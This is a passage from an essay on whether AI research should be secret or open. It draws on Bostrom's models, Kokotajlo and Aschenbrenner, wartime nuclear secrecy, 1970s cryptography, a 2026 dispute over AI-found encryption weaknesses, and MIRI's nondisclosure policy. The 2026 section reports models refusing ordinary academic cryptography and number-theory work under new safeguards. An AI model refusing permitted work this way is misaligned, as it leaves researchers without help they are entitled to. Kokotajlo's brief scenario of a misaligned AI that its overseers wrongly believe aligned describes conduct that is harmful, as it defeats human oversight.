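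But open publication also makes the research available to terrorists. Hibbard replied that good people would build better AIs than bad people and use them for protection. His reply depended on democracies leading the field and on progress being slow enough for politics to keep up. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which governments have arguably been right to keep secret. He argued that those who control a weapon that only destroys have good reason not to use it, while an elite that used AI selfishly would become more powerful. That is a reason to worry about whoever holds the secret, but it does little to address the concern that people would use a published method to do harm.

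Goertzel and Pitt admitted that someone could turn an open project into something terribly destructive. They pointed out that a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorists seldom use it, apparently because few of them have the skill to turn it into working technology. If so, the need for tacit knowledge, which keeps students out of the field, also protects the public, although AI agents can now supply some of that knowledge.

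Bostrom worried about technologies that make attack much cheaper than defence. If a destructive microbe became cheap to engineer and very expensive to stop, each additional group able to make one would raise the chance of disaster. He also doubted that many competing AIs would restrain one another, because systems built from the same published code might have the same flaw.

In *Transparent AGI* (2016), Goertzel argued that whether to publish depends on what AGI turns out to be. If it is one simple trick, there is a reasonable argument for keeping it secret, provided one trusts the people who know it. If AGI is a complicated system that takes years of small improvements, the secrets will probably leak as staff change jobs, and a large community can contribute more of the parts. Today's language models partly fit both cases, because the general recipe is simple and public but many of the improvements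 that make it work well are not.

### What secrecy does to small groups

Bostrom described the advantage of large groups with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an AGI takes *k* separate ideas and that a researcher has each of them at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance that one person finds a particular idea within *y* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*)

where e^(−*ry*) is the chance of not finding it. A group of *n* people finds ideas *n* times as fast, so its chance is

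*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*)

The lone researcher needs all *k* ideas and succeeds with probability *p*^*k*. The group succeeds with probability *q*^*k*, which makes its chance (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as good. For *ry* = 0.1 and a group of ten:

| Ideas still to find | One researcher | Group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |
| 2 | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |

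When nobody shares anything, a newcomer has to find all three ideas and has almost no chance. If others publish two of them, the newcomer's chance becomes about 110 times as high, while the group's becomes only about 2.5 times as high, rising from 25% to 63%.

Most of the group's advantage comes from sharing. If ten people work separately without sharing, the chance that at least one of them finds all three ideas is about 0.9%, compared with 25% if they pool what they find. Small groups outside a closed laboratory can therefore make up much of the difference by being open with one another. More time also narrows the gap. If everyone works ten times as long, the group's advantage for three ideas falls from a factor of 293 to about four, although in a race the group would usually have finished long before then.

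The model leaves out computing power. Bostrom thought that if chips were the bottleneck, publishing the algorithms would favour governments, large companies and others who could already afford chips. A student who had all the ideas but no chips would still be unable to build AGI. If the bottleneck was a final clever idea, Bostrom thought publication would improve a small group's chances.

It also assumes that a newcomer finds ideas as fast as an insider does. But newcomers have to learn the field first, and secrecy makes that harder. If a newcomer works at half the insiders' rate, the group's advantage for three ideas rises from 293 times to about 2,200. On the other hand, a newcomer may be able to join the group instead of competing with it. In that case, whom the group hires matters more than how many ideas it publishes.

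### Why laboratories publish without being told to

Publication can be good for business. Bostrom argued that even a company that cares nothing for the public good has a reason to let its researchers publish, because this helps it hire able young researchers, who want to show their skill. Publishing also lets managers compare their own research with outside work. A company can still patent the results, since a patent requires publication.

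But employers can attract people by means other than publication. Aschenbrenner gave the example of quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. If such firms can hire well, publication isn't essential for recruiting. Publication matters more to unknown applicants, who need it as a credential.

Philosophers of science have asked more generally why scientists share results that could help their rivals. Michael Strevens thinks scientists have a reason to keep unfinished work secret, although they would all be better off if everyone shared, so they need something like a social contract. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argued that they often don't need one, because they can claim credit for each step along the way. He proved that scientists who want as much credit as possible will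 publish every step if the early steps earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as the later ones.

One of his examples shows what happens when they don't. Ana and Ben, two equally fast scientists, work on a project with two steps. Each step is worth 16 points of credit, but the second takes only a third as long as the first. Suppose Ana finishes the first step before Ben. If she publishes, she gets 16 points and an even chance of the other 16, for an average of 24. If she keeps quiet, she can start on the easy step while Ben is still on the hard one. She then has a 75% chance of finishing before Ben catches up and claiming all 32 points. Otherwise, Ben publishes the first step, and she has an even chance of the last 16. Her average is 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 8 = 26, so she keeps quiet, as Ben would in her place.

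Suppose instead that the two steps are equally hard and that Ben would publish. By the same arithmetic, Ana should keep quiet once the second step is worth more than twice as much as the first. Heesen mentions a real case of this kind. The physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the theory of the laser and then seem to have lost the race to build one, partly because their paper had encouraged other teams.

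A company that builds the first AGI could earn far more than twice what it would get for any result along the way. Heesen's condition is therefore likely to fail for the companies closest to AGI, even if it holds for most professors. This would explain why universities can be very open while companies in the same field are very closed. It also suggests that those who want companies to publish capabilities research will have to pay them or require them to do so. Companies may be more willing to publish safety methods, since sharing these gives up less of their lead.

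### Secret training and locked laboratories

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race that someone would win by neglecting safety or using AGI to seize power. He explained why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

Kokotajlo expected the first company to reach AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to automate its own research. The company would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and an order to stop. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned AI (one not acting as intended) that those in charge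 believed was aligned. Even if they were right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He no longer thought the race was a good reason for secrecy, because rivals would go about as fast as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what was happening even if the American public didn't, and noted that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had once hoped that the right people would get to AGI first, but now thought that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

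Kokotajlo proposed partial openness. Companies would announce what their best internal systems can do and publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that they aren't endangering the public. Employees would be free to criticise it. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was using internally, but the weights would stay secret. He estimated that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the safety case. He accepted that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and said he wasn't confident in the details.

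In the comments on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader thought the disclosures would help other American companies a great deal by showing them which research directions worked and helping them raise money. Someone replied that a rule for every company should be judged by its overall effect, and asked whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind. Another reader worried that any such programme would create a self-selected caste with access to the best models.

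Aschenbrenner had made nearly the opposite case the year before. He thought American laboratories were on course to leak the main breakthroughs behind AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Thousands of people knew the important secrets, most of them had not had background checks, and some discussed the secrets at parties. He thought only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough, so a laboratory could vet them, keep them apart from other teams and monitor them. Eventually, staff would need security clearances, work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave.

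Such security measures would slow research down. Aschenbrenner answered that America would do better to work at 90% of its former speed and keep its advantage than to have rivals steal all of it. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. But *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow safety research as well as capabilities research. A task force of about forty people from across the industry is preparing for such security anyway. In the talk *Security*, one of its leaders said they wanted to make it possible for American laboratories to have the highest level of protection within three years.

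Aschenbrenner's and Kokotajlo's positions are partly compatible. Both want to protect the weights, and a company could also keep its training methods secret while telling the public what its models can do and letting outsiders test them. That would address much of Kokotajlo's concern about oversight, but it would help much less if someone wanted to learn how to build such systems. Under Aschenbrenner's rules, even a new employee might see only one part of the work.

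### What only data can settle

Most of these disagreements are about how large the effects are. Bostrom could show that a closer race makes it harder to pause and that outside critics can improve safety work, but not which effect matters more. Kokotajlo's change of mind depended on whether rivals speed up when they learn what the leader has. The case for locking down laboratories depends on secrets lasting long enough to be useful. Researchers in three of the interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) doubted that they would, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and other researchers make the same discoveries. Measuring how long rivals take to match an unpublished method would be better evidence than these researchers' opinions.

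Testing the argument that more people looking at a system will find more of its faults would require a count of the serious faults outsiders find in open and closed systems, adjusted for how many people looked. The argument about recruitment needs evidence that able young researchers turn down employers who won't let them publish. To learn how closed publication affects newcomers, it would be most useful to compare the people a laboratory hired before and after it stopped publishing, including how many already knew someone there. Closed laboratories have these hiring records but little reason to release them.

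## Training under secrecy in nuclear physics and cryptography

AI companies keep their hiring records private, but the histories of nuclear physics and cryptography can partly substitute for them. The United States government spent decades trying to keep important parts of both fields secret. Enough time has passed to see who entered each field anyway, who didn't, and what students could learn from public sources.

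### Physicists stop publishing

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found signs that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists soon realised that if each split released enough new neutrons, the process might sustain itself and perhaps power a bomb. Early in 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in America and France not to publish such results, to keep them from Germany. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published its count of the neutrons released that spring, and the Americans then published theirs.

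A second attempt, in 1940, did better because journal editors took part. They sent papers on fission to a committee that the physicist Gregory Breit had organised, and it advised them which to hold back. The journals recorded when each paper had arrived and printed it after the war, so its authors could still claim the discovery. That was fair to established physicists, but a student looking for a job in 1941 couldn't show anyone a paper that wouldn't be published until 1946.

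Students could still read earlier papers. In January 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton published a review of about a hundred papers on fission. A letter he wrote later that year, about the element now called plutonium, wasn't published until 1946. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried anything on fission, guessed from this that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

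### Los Alamos as a closed school

Secrecy also limited what scientists working on the bomb knew about the project. Reed (2017) explains in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* that when scientists began to gather at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in April 1943 to design the bomb, most had worked on fission but few knew how big the project was. The physicist Robert Serber brought them up to date in a series of lectures. Edward Condon turned the lectures into 24 pages of notes, *The Los Alamos Primer*, which scientists who arrived later were given, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

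The notes begin with the goal, which was to build a practical weapon. Serber then gave a short course on the physics of fission, estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and how much damage it would do, and discussed ways of setting it off. He covered the problems the laboratory had yet to solve as well as what physicists already knew.

According to Intel Today's *The Los Alamos Primer* (2017), J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, chose to teach everybody the whole plan instead of dividing technical information between departments, and this made the staff better at solving problems. That account is consistent with what happened in 1944, when the planned bomb design turned out not to work with plutonium and Oppenheimer quickly reorganised several groups to develop another. People who knew only about their own part would probably have taken longer to change course. Los Alamos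 was closed to outsiders but fairly open inside, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan for AI laboratories would also restrict what staff could learn about each other's work.

Serber's listeners had learned their physics at open universities, and his lectures added the secret part once they had joined the project. The notes alone are hard to learn from. Reed points out that Serber had no time for detailed derivations, so his results often seem to come from nowhere. He estimated that a chain reaction needs 200 kilograms of uranium-235, about four times the correct amount, partly because he had simplified how neutrons escape from the surface, which someone in the room could have asked him about.

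The government declassified the notes in 1965, but a reviewer quoted by University of California Press said they had not been widely available. The press published them as a book in 1992, with Serber's annotations and a better calculation. Outsiders therefore waited 49 years for something like the explanations newcomers heard in 1943.

Oppenheimer recruited many people he already knew. Serber, for example, had joined his research group in 1934 and had looked after his graduate students for a time. But army security officers could overrule Oppenheimer on political grounds. In 1943 they refused to clear David Bohm, a graduate student of his with communist ties. The government had also classified the calculations for Bohm's thesis, so he couldn't write it up, and Berkeley gave him his doctorate on Oppenheimer's word. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who was 18 when he started, passed the checks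 to work at Los Alamos and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Open physics around a secret core

In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government published a report by the physicist Henry Smyth that covered the project's history and general physics but left out the design of the bomb. Officials then released much of the basic research. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept the rest secret, including information about weapons discovered by people outside the government. Universities could teach anyone nuclear physics, but not bomb design.

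The border between open and closed subjects moved over time. In 1955, after the government had released a lot of previously closed reactor technology, Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago opened a school of nuclear engineering for students from abroad.

In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, the historian David Kaiser (2012) compared how quickly the yearly number of new American physics doctorates grew before and after the Second World War. It doubled every 1.7 years between 1945 and 1951, whereas at the pace of the 1930s doubling would have taken 18 years. Over six years, the 1930s pace would have increased the number by about a quarter (2^(6/18) ≈ 1.26), while the postwar pace increased it more than elevenfold (2^(6/1.7) ≈ 11.5). Some of this growth was recovery, because the war had emptied the graduate schools. But by the mid-1950s, American universities were awarding as many physics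 doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

Kaiser's comparison suggests that secrecy about weapons did not stunt the training of physicists, because the countries with the most weapons work to hide trained more of them. Physics doctorates jumped in Britain and Canada, America's partners in the wartime project, as they did in the United States, but their growth in those two countries soon fell back to the pace of other subjects or below it. The Soviet Union was most like the United States, and its supply of new physicists grew by an average of 10.7% a year between 1951 and 1974.

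Money is a more likely explanation for the boom than secrecy. Kaiser (2020) told his students in *Cold War Classroom* that the armed forces supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in America in 1949 and 98% in 1954. The armed forces wanted a reserve of physicists and funded many who would never see a secret document. The boom ended when the government cut its spending around 1970. At one American Physical Society meeting in 1970, 1,010 job-hunters competed for 63 jobs.

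The totals don't show the people whom clearances kept out, some of them from work that involved no secrets. In 1948, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the nuclear programme, began funding fellowships for young scientists, most of whom did unclassified research. The next year, Congress learned that one fellow, Hans Freistadt, who was studying general relativity in North Carolina, belonged to the Communist Party. His critics thought public money shouldn't train communists, whatever they were studying. Many scientists replied that people without access to secrets didn't need a security check, and that political tests would drive away good students. Congress sided with the critics and required the FBI to investigate every fellow. The National Research Council, which had been choosing the fellows, objected to those terms, and the commission scaled the programme back.

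Connections could also be a disadvantage. A student who had learned from Oppenheimer, the best-placed insider in the field, could later come under suspicion for it. In the lecture *"Atomic Secrets," Physicists, and the Cold War*, Kaiser (2007) noted that theoretical physicists became the most frequent targets of the anticommunist investigations. There were more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954, all involving people connected to Oppenheimer.

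### How outsiders built a public field of cryptography

Cryptography started with far less public teaching than physics. Before the mid-1970s, universities offered hardly any courses in it, so an American who wanted to study modern codes usually had to join the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, or one of the few companies that worked on them. The NSA hired only citizens who could get a security clearance.

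Whitfield Diffie, a programmer without a doctorate, spent part of 1973 and 1974 travelling around the United States, looking for libraries and people who would talk to him about cryptography. He then worked with Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford. In 1976 they published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if somebody listens to everything they send.

The method is easy to try with small numbers. Alice and Bob publicly choose 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 6, works out 3⁶, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7, does the same with 3⁷ and sends her 11. Alice raises Bob's 11 to the power 6, and Bob raises Alice's 15 to the power 7. Both divide by 17 and get the remainder 8, which is their key. A listener has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11 but not the 6 or the 7. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody in 1976 knew a practical way to find the secret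 numbers.

Public-key cryptography was within reach of a beginner. In 1974, Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a different approach to it as a course project. His teacher wasn't interested, so he dropped the course and kept working on it. At GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had secretly worked out the main methods between 1970 and 1974. Cocks was a young mathematician who had only just joined when the agency gave him the problem, one of its best. The public didn't learn of his work until 1997.

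American officials tried several ways of controlling the new research. In July 1977, an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. The agency said he had acted on his own. Merkle and another student, Stephen Pohlig, were about to present papers with Hellman at a conference. Stanford's lawyers thought a court case would do more harm to a student than to a tenured professor, so Hellman gave the talks while the students stood beside him.

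In 1978, the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and lifted it about two months later after protests. In 1980, Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA public-key system, learned that the NSA wanted to fund part of a proposal he had submitted to the National Science Foundation. He refused because he feared the agency would then control what he could publish.

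Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, also tried persuasion. At his request, a group of academics and officials worked out a scheme in which researchers would send the agency their papers before publication and it could ask for changes. The group adopted the scheme in 1981 over the objections of Davida, who was a member. Researchers could decline to submit their papers or to make the changes, so a student needed nobody's permission to publish. This is probably why the scheme did little to hold the field back.

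Cryptographers held a conference in Santa Barbara in 1981 and founded an international association the next year. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, published a definition of secure encryption. They could build on public research, almost none of which had existed ten years earlier. Both later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Secrecy still kept some knowledge out of the public field. In the 1970s, IBM's designers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the American encryption standard to resist it. They kept the attack secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham, a doctoral student in Israel, and his supervisor Adi Shamir rediscovered it and published it around 1990. Until then, for about 15 years, students could read the whole standard but could not learn why parts of it were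 designed as they were.

Export law also affected teaching. In the 1990s, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to teach a course that included encryption software. He sued the government because he feared that letting foreign students attend would count as an illegal export. By 2000, the courts had begun to treat source code as protected speech, and the government had relaxed most of its rules on exporting encryption.

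### The dispute of 2026

The argument returned when AI models became good at finding weaknesses in codes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. AI companies were more secretive about what they found next. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. They hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

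Accounts of what followed differ. Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that all three companies paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei wasn't sure that all three had. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptography, let the agency see important findings first, and reduce the help ordinary customers get from the models in finding weaknesses. Governments have seldom used clearances to restrict theoretical science. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work, as Bohm had in 1943.

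Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the public was in no immediate danger. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

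The companies cited Goldwasser (2026), who had argued the day before, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that such research should not be slowed. She accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing a discovery that threatens systems in use, since engineers may need time to protect them. But she argued that people trust modern codes because researchers have spent decades trying to break them in public, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject.

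History partly supports her argument. Outsiders reinvented GCHQ's methods within a few years, without a leak. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer, so a secret can sometimes last long enough for people to replace a vulnerable system. How long a secret would last now depends on how far behind the competitors are. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

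Withholding a method also affects students differently from withholding the weakness it exposed. Engineers can replace a vulnerable code in a few years, and there is then little reason to hide its weakness. Students could keep learning from the method after that, but the companies have not said when they might publish it.

The restrictions on the models reached universities within days. On 8 December, Anthropic barred customers from using its model Claude to crack encryption (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*, 2026). In *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026), the cryptographer Paul Grubbs wrote that colleagues were finding leading models unwilling to help with ordinary academic work that the models would have helped with weeks earlier. Anthropic's safeguards apply even to customers it has verified for security work, and the company admits that they may block the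 design of new codes and some research in number theory. It expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus model, or about one in 17,000. But cryptographers are such a small share of users that many of them could lose help without raising that figure much.

Grubbs expected large companies to negotiate exceptions, leaving start-ups and independent researchers with the restricted models. He also thought some of the best young cryptographers would choose not to study in the United States, and others would leave universities for AI companies, where they would work in secret. Grubbs opposed the rules and made these predictions in the first days after they took effect.

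### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A company's confidentiality agreement is much weaker than the Atomic Energy Act. It binds only the people who sign it, so a professor who rediscovers a company's training method can teach it to anyone. Rejection by one company is also less serious than losing a clearance, since the applicant can try another. But a company doesn't have to give a reason, and if all the laboratories with the best methods hire through the same circle of acquaintances, someone outside that circle may have no more access to those methods than someone without a clearance has to classified work. The NSA's proposed rules would add a government check to the companies' own.

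The growth in physics may be an even weaker guide to AI. The US government paid to train physicists in open universities while it kept bomb design secret, and American universities awarded 24,000 physics doctorates between 1945 and 1975. AI companies do fund some students, but each has less reason than a government to train people who may end up working for a competitor. If these companies keep their methods private and nobody else pays for large-scale public teaching, AI could become as secretive as nuclear physics without a similar expansion in training.

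Scarce materials also made it safer to publish nuclear physics. Reed describes the enormous factories that the wartime project needed to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. They employed hundreds of thousands of people and cost almost $2 billion at the time, so a student who knew the physics was still far from being able to build a bomb. Diffie and Hellman needed little more than paper for their work in cryptography, so officials had no comparable materials to control.

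AI falls somewhere between nuclear physics and cryptography. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, which governments can track and restrict. But chips have many ordinary uses, and anyone can rent them. Better algorithms also reduce the number needed, while no discovery will let someone build a bomb without fissile material. Stealing a model's weights also gives the thief the finished model, whereas someone who steals the plans of a bomb still has to make the plutonium. This is a good reason to guard the weights closely, but it doesn't by itself justify keeping students away from the methods.

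For students, a shortage of computing power may be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of plutonium was. Most physicists could do good research without ever handling a bomb's core, but Hugging Face's engineers found that some faults show up only in full-size training runs.

AI research also changes faster than nuclear physics or cryptography. A student in 1950 could rely on fission working the same way 20 years later, even if the government hid some of the details, but methods for training models soon go out of date. A company's secret may therefore be of little use by the time it gets out. So the company could publish older methods at less risk than a government takes when it declassifies a weapon.

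In the 1977 cryptography dispute, officials could threaten to stop Merkle and Pohlig from presenting their work, but they couldn't take away the tools the students had used to do it. By contrast, a cryptography student in 2026 who relies on an AI model can lose access to it overnight if the company that provides it changes its rules.

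## An institute that stopped publishing: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose to keep its work secret. In 2012, under its former name, it was already planning for a team that might have to work in private. In November 2018 it announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful if only because it would generate data on the consequences. Some of that data now exists, but it comes from one small institute with unusual ideas about AI.

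### The reasons and the expected costs

Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post several colleagues helped write. Since 2017, MIRI had been looking for a way to build AI that would be easier to understand and direct than neural networks trained in the usual way. Soares called the aim "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident.

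MIRI was in a hurry, he wrote, because it thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time away from developing better ones. He also doubted that outsiders would get much from them. The physicist Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later turned into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. MIRI's work was still at the stage of Faraday's notes, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

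The third reason was that MIRI's insights might speed up capabilities research. Soares compared two kinds of insight. One kind is like interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of one rounded value. This shows how large the rounding error could be, but it doesn't make anything run faster. If MIRI's insights were of this kind, Soares thought it should spread them as widely as possible. The other kind is like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would have, and that finding out might take many years.

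He also believed secrecy helped people think. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding any idea that might turn out to be dangerous, and this could rule out most of the deep ones. They reported that their brainstorming went further on closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would get out. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea with colleagues and judge its safety only before making it public. This is the most original of the reasons, but the evidence for it is weak. MIRI later remarked that small research retreats tend to produce unusually good conversations, so the retreats may have helped more than the secrecy.

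Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would lose insights that could have sped up their work.
- MIRI would get less useful feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships.

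He expected these drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would work hard to reduce the first, he wasn't very worried about the second, and he thought it would probably suffer the other three in full. MIRI had kept its research open in earlier years because it then depended more on outreach and was more limited by funding.

MIRI allowed exceptions. Evan Hubinger joined after an internship at OpenAI on the understanding that his research would stay public by default, because he wanted to collaborate with people elsewhere. In 2020 he published a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also started mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, and each published a piece of work from the mentoring, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Under the usual policy, a mentor could have taught them just as much, but they would have had less published work to show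 future employers.

### Hiring people who couldn't read the research

In 2012, the institute wanted mathematicians of olympiad standard. In 2018, Soares wanted people about as capable as a very good Google programmer, and wrote that they needed no doctorate, no background in machine learning, no research experience and no "1-in-a-million test score". The new research involved writing software to test ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, so good engineers could speed it up. To work on the most exciting projects, these engineers would have to move to Berkeley.

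MIRI found recruits mainly through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. Participants spent four and a half days, all expenses paid, discussing the risks of AI and how to reason about them. People could apply or be nominated by a friend, but places went only to those whom MIRI's recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, "arbitrarily" judged to be probably good enough to hire. By 2019, MIRI typically found its hires and the people it tried out for jobs at these workshops. It held eight that year and planned ten for 2020 (*MIRI's 2019 Fundraiser*).

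MIRI offered programmers who weren't ready grants to leave their jobs and study. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for this retraining programme, which was to support each person for three to six months. Mathematicians could still apply for a summer fellowship or internship related to MIRI's older, published research. In the summer of 2018, MIRI had 30 fellows and six interns.

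These programmes did bring people into the field. CFAR's *August Newsletter* counted eight workshop alumni who had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, not necessarily at MIRI, and about half of them said the workshops had played a substantial part. The workshops also let MIRI see how strangers thought, which partly made up for having fewer outside collaborators. But they were a labour-intensive substitute for publishing. The series took about a third of CFAR's staff time (CFAR 2019), whereas a published paper can reach thousands of readers, and those who find a mistake in it or extend it demonstrate their ability.

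It is hard to say how much of this effort was a response to secrecy. The workshops began in February 2018, nine months before MIRI announced the policy, and MIRI would have needed engineers for the new research even if it had published everything. It also had more money than before. To isolate the policy's effect, one would want to know how many good people decided not to apply, but that number is hard to find.

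In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), Viktoriya (not Krakovna) describes a bad experience applying from Russia for a software job in February 2020. She did well on a multiple-choice test, but Shlegeris rejected her and sent her a list of tasks that might change his mind. She finished one, which took about a week. Two months later he told her the pandemic had disrupted hiring and he would put her on a contact list for when it resumed. She never heard from MIRI about the job again, although it left the advertisement up and hired at least three other people in the meantime.

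Commenters mostly blamed poor administration. One who had worked there said MIRI had software for tracking applicants but nobody checked whether any had slipped through. Viktoriya suspected MIRI no longer needed programmers. She may have been right, since by the end of 2020 it was abandoning the research it had wanted them for. Either could have happened at an institute that published everything, but secrecy did make it harder for her to judge MIRI. As she pointed out, a talented outsider who can't read an institute's research may judge it by its website, and MIRI's was years out of date in places.

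### How the secret research ended

In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to different experiments.

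Soares did not mention secrecy in any of his three explanations, but it may have contributed to the first. Outside readers might have found a flaw sooner, or been as baffled as they were by MIRI's earlier papers. Most research this ambitious fails anyway. The pandemic also makes the effect of secrecy harder to judge, although MIRI thought the pandemic had helped. Many of its researchers had moved to quieter places in March 2020 to live and work together, and MIRI credited the arrangement with faster feedback. It said the biggest resulting change of direction was dropping the 2017 research.

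The policy also makes it difficult to learn from the failure. A student can't study what MIRI tried, and another institute might spend three years on the same idea. A lack of leaks wouldn't prove that the policy had worked either, because competitors have little use for ideas their inventors gave up on. People who knew some of the secrets did take jobs elsewhere, as Muehlhauser had feared in 2012. Edward Kmett, a Haskell programmer and former MIRI researcher, became head of software at Groq, which makes chips for running AI. He wrote that he was still trying to remove obstacles to MIRI's work.

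MIRI had less trouble with money than Soares had expected. By December 2020, it had received about $6.4 million that year, $4.38 million of it from Open Philanthropy, and it didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser. Small donors have only public information to go on, unlike a large funder, who can question researchers in private. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked for a list of past projects with their costs, and argued that withholding most of one's work is a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no such list because it wanted the freedom to try odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI accepted that some donors would give less as a result.

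### Learning inside a closed project

Secrecy at MIRI sometimes kept even its own researchers from learning from each other. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many colleagues had secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, in case someone had to reveal that they had a secret project. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor left before the 2018 announcement, so some of the secrecy began before the policy.

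Taylor also had a serious mental health crisis in 2017 and thought the atmosphere at MIRI had contributed to it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander blamed the influence of a group outside the institute, and Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Soares believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered but thought she had misunderstood him in places. Because the causes are so disputed, her illness is poor evidence about secrecy. Her description of the rule against asking is more useful, because such a rule would have limited what any newcomer could learn.

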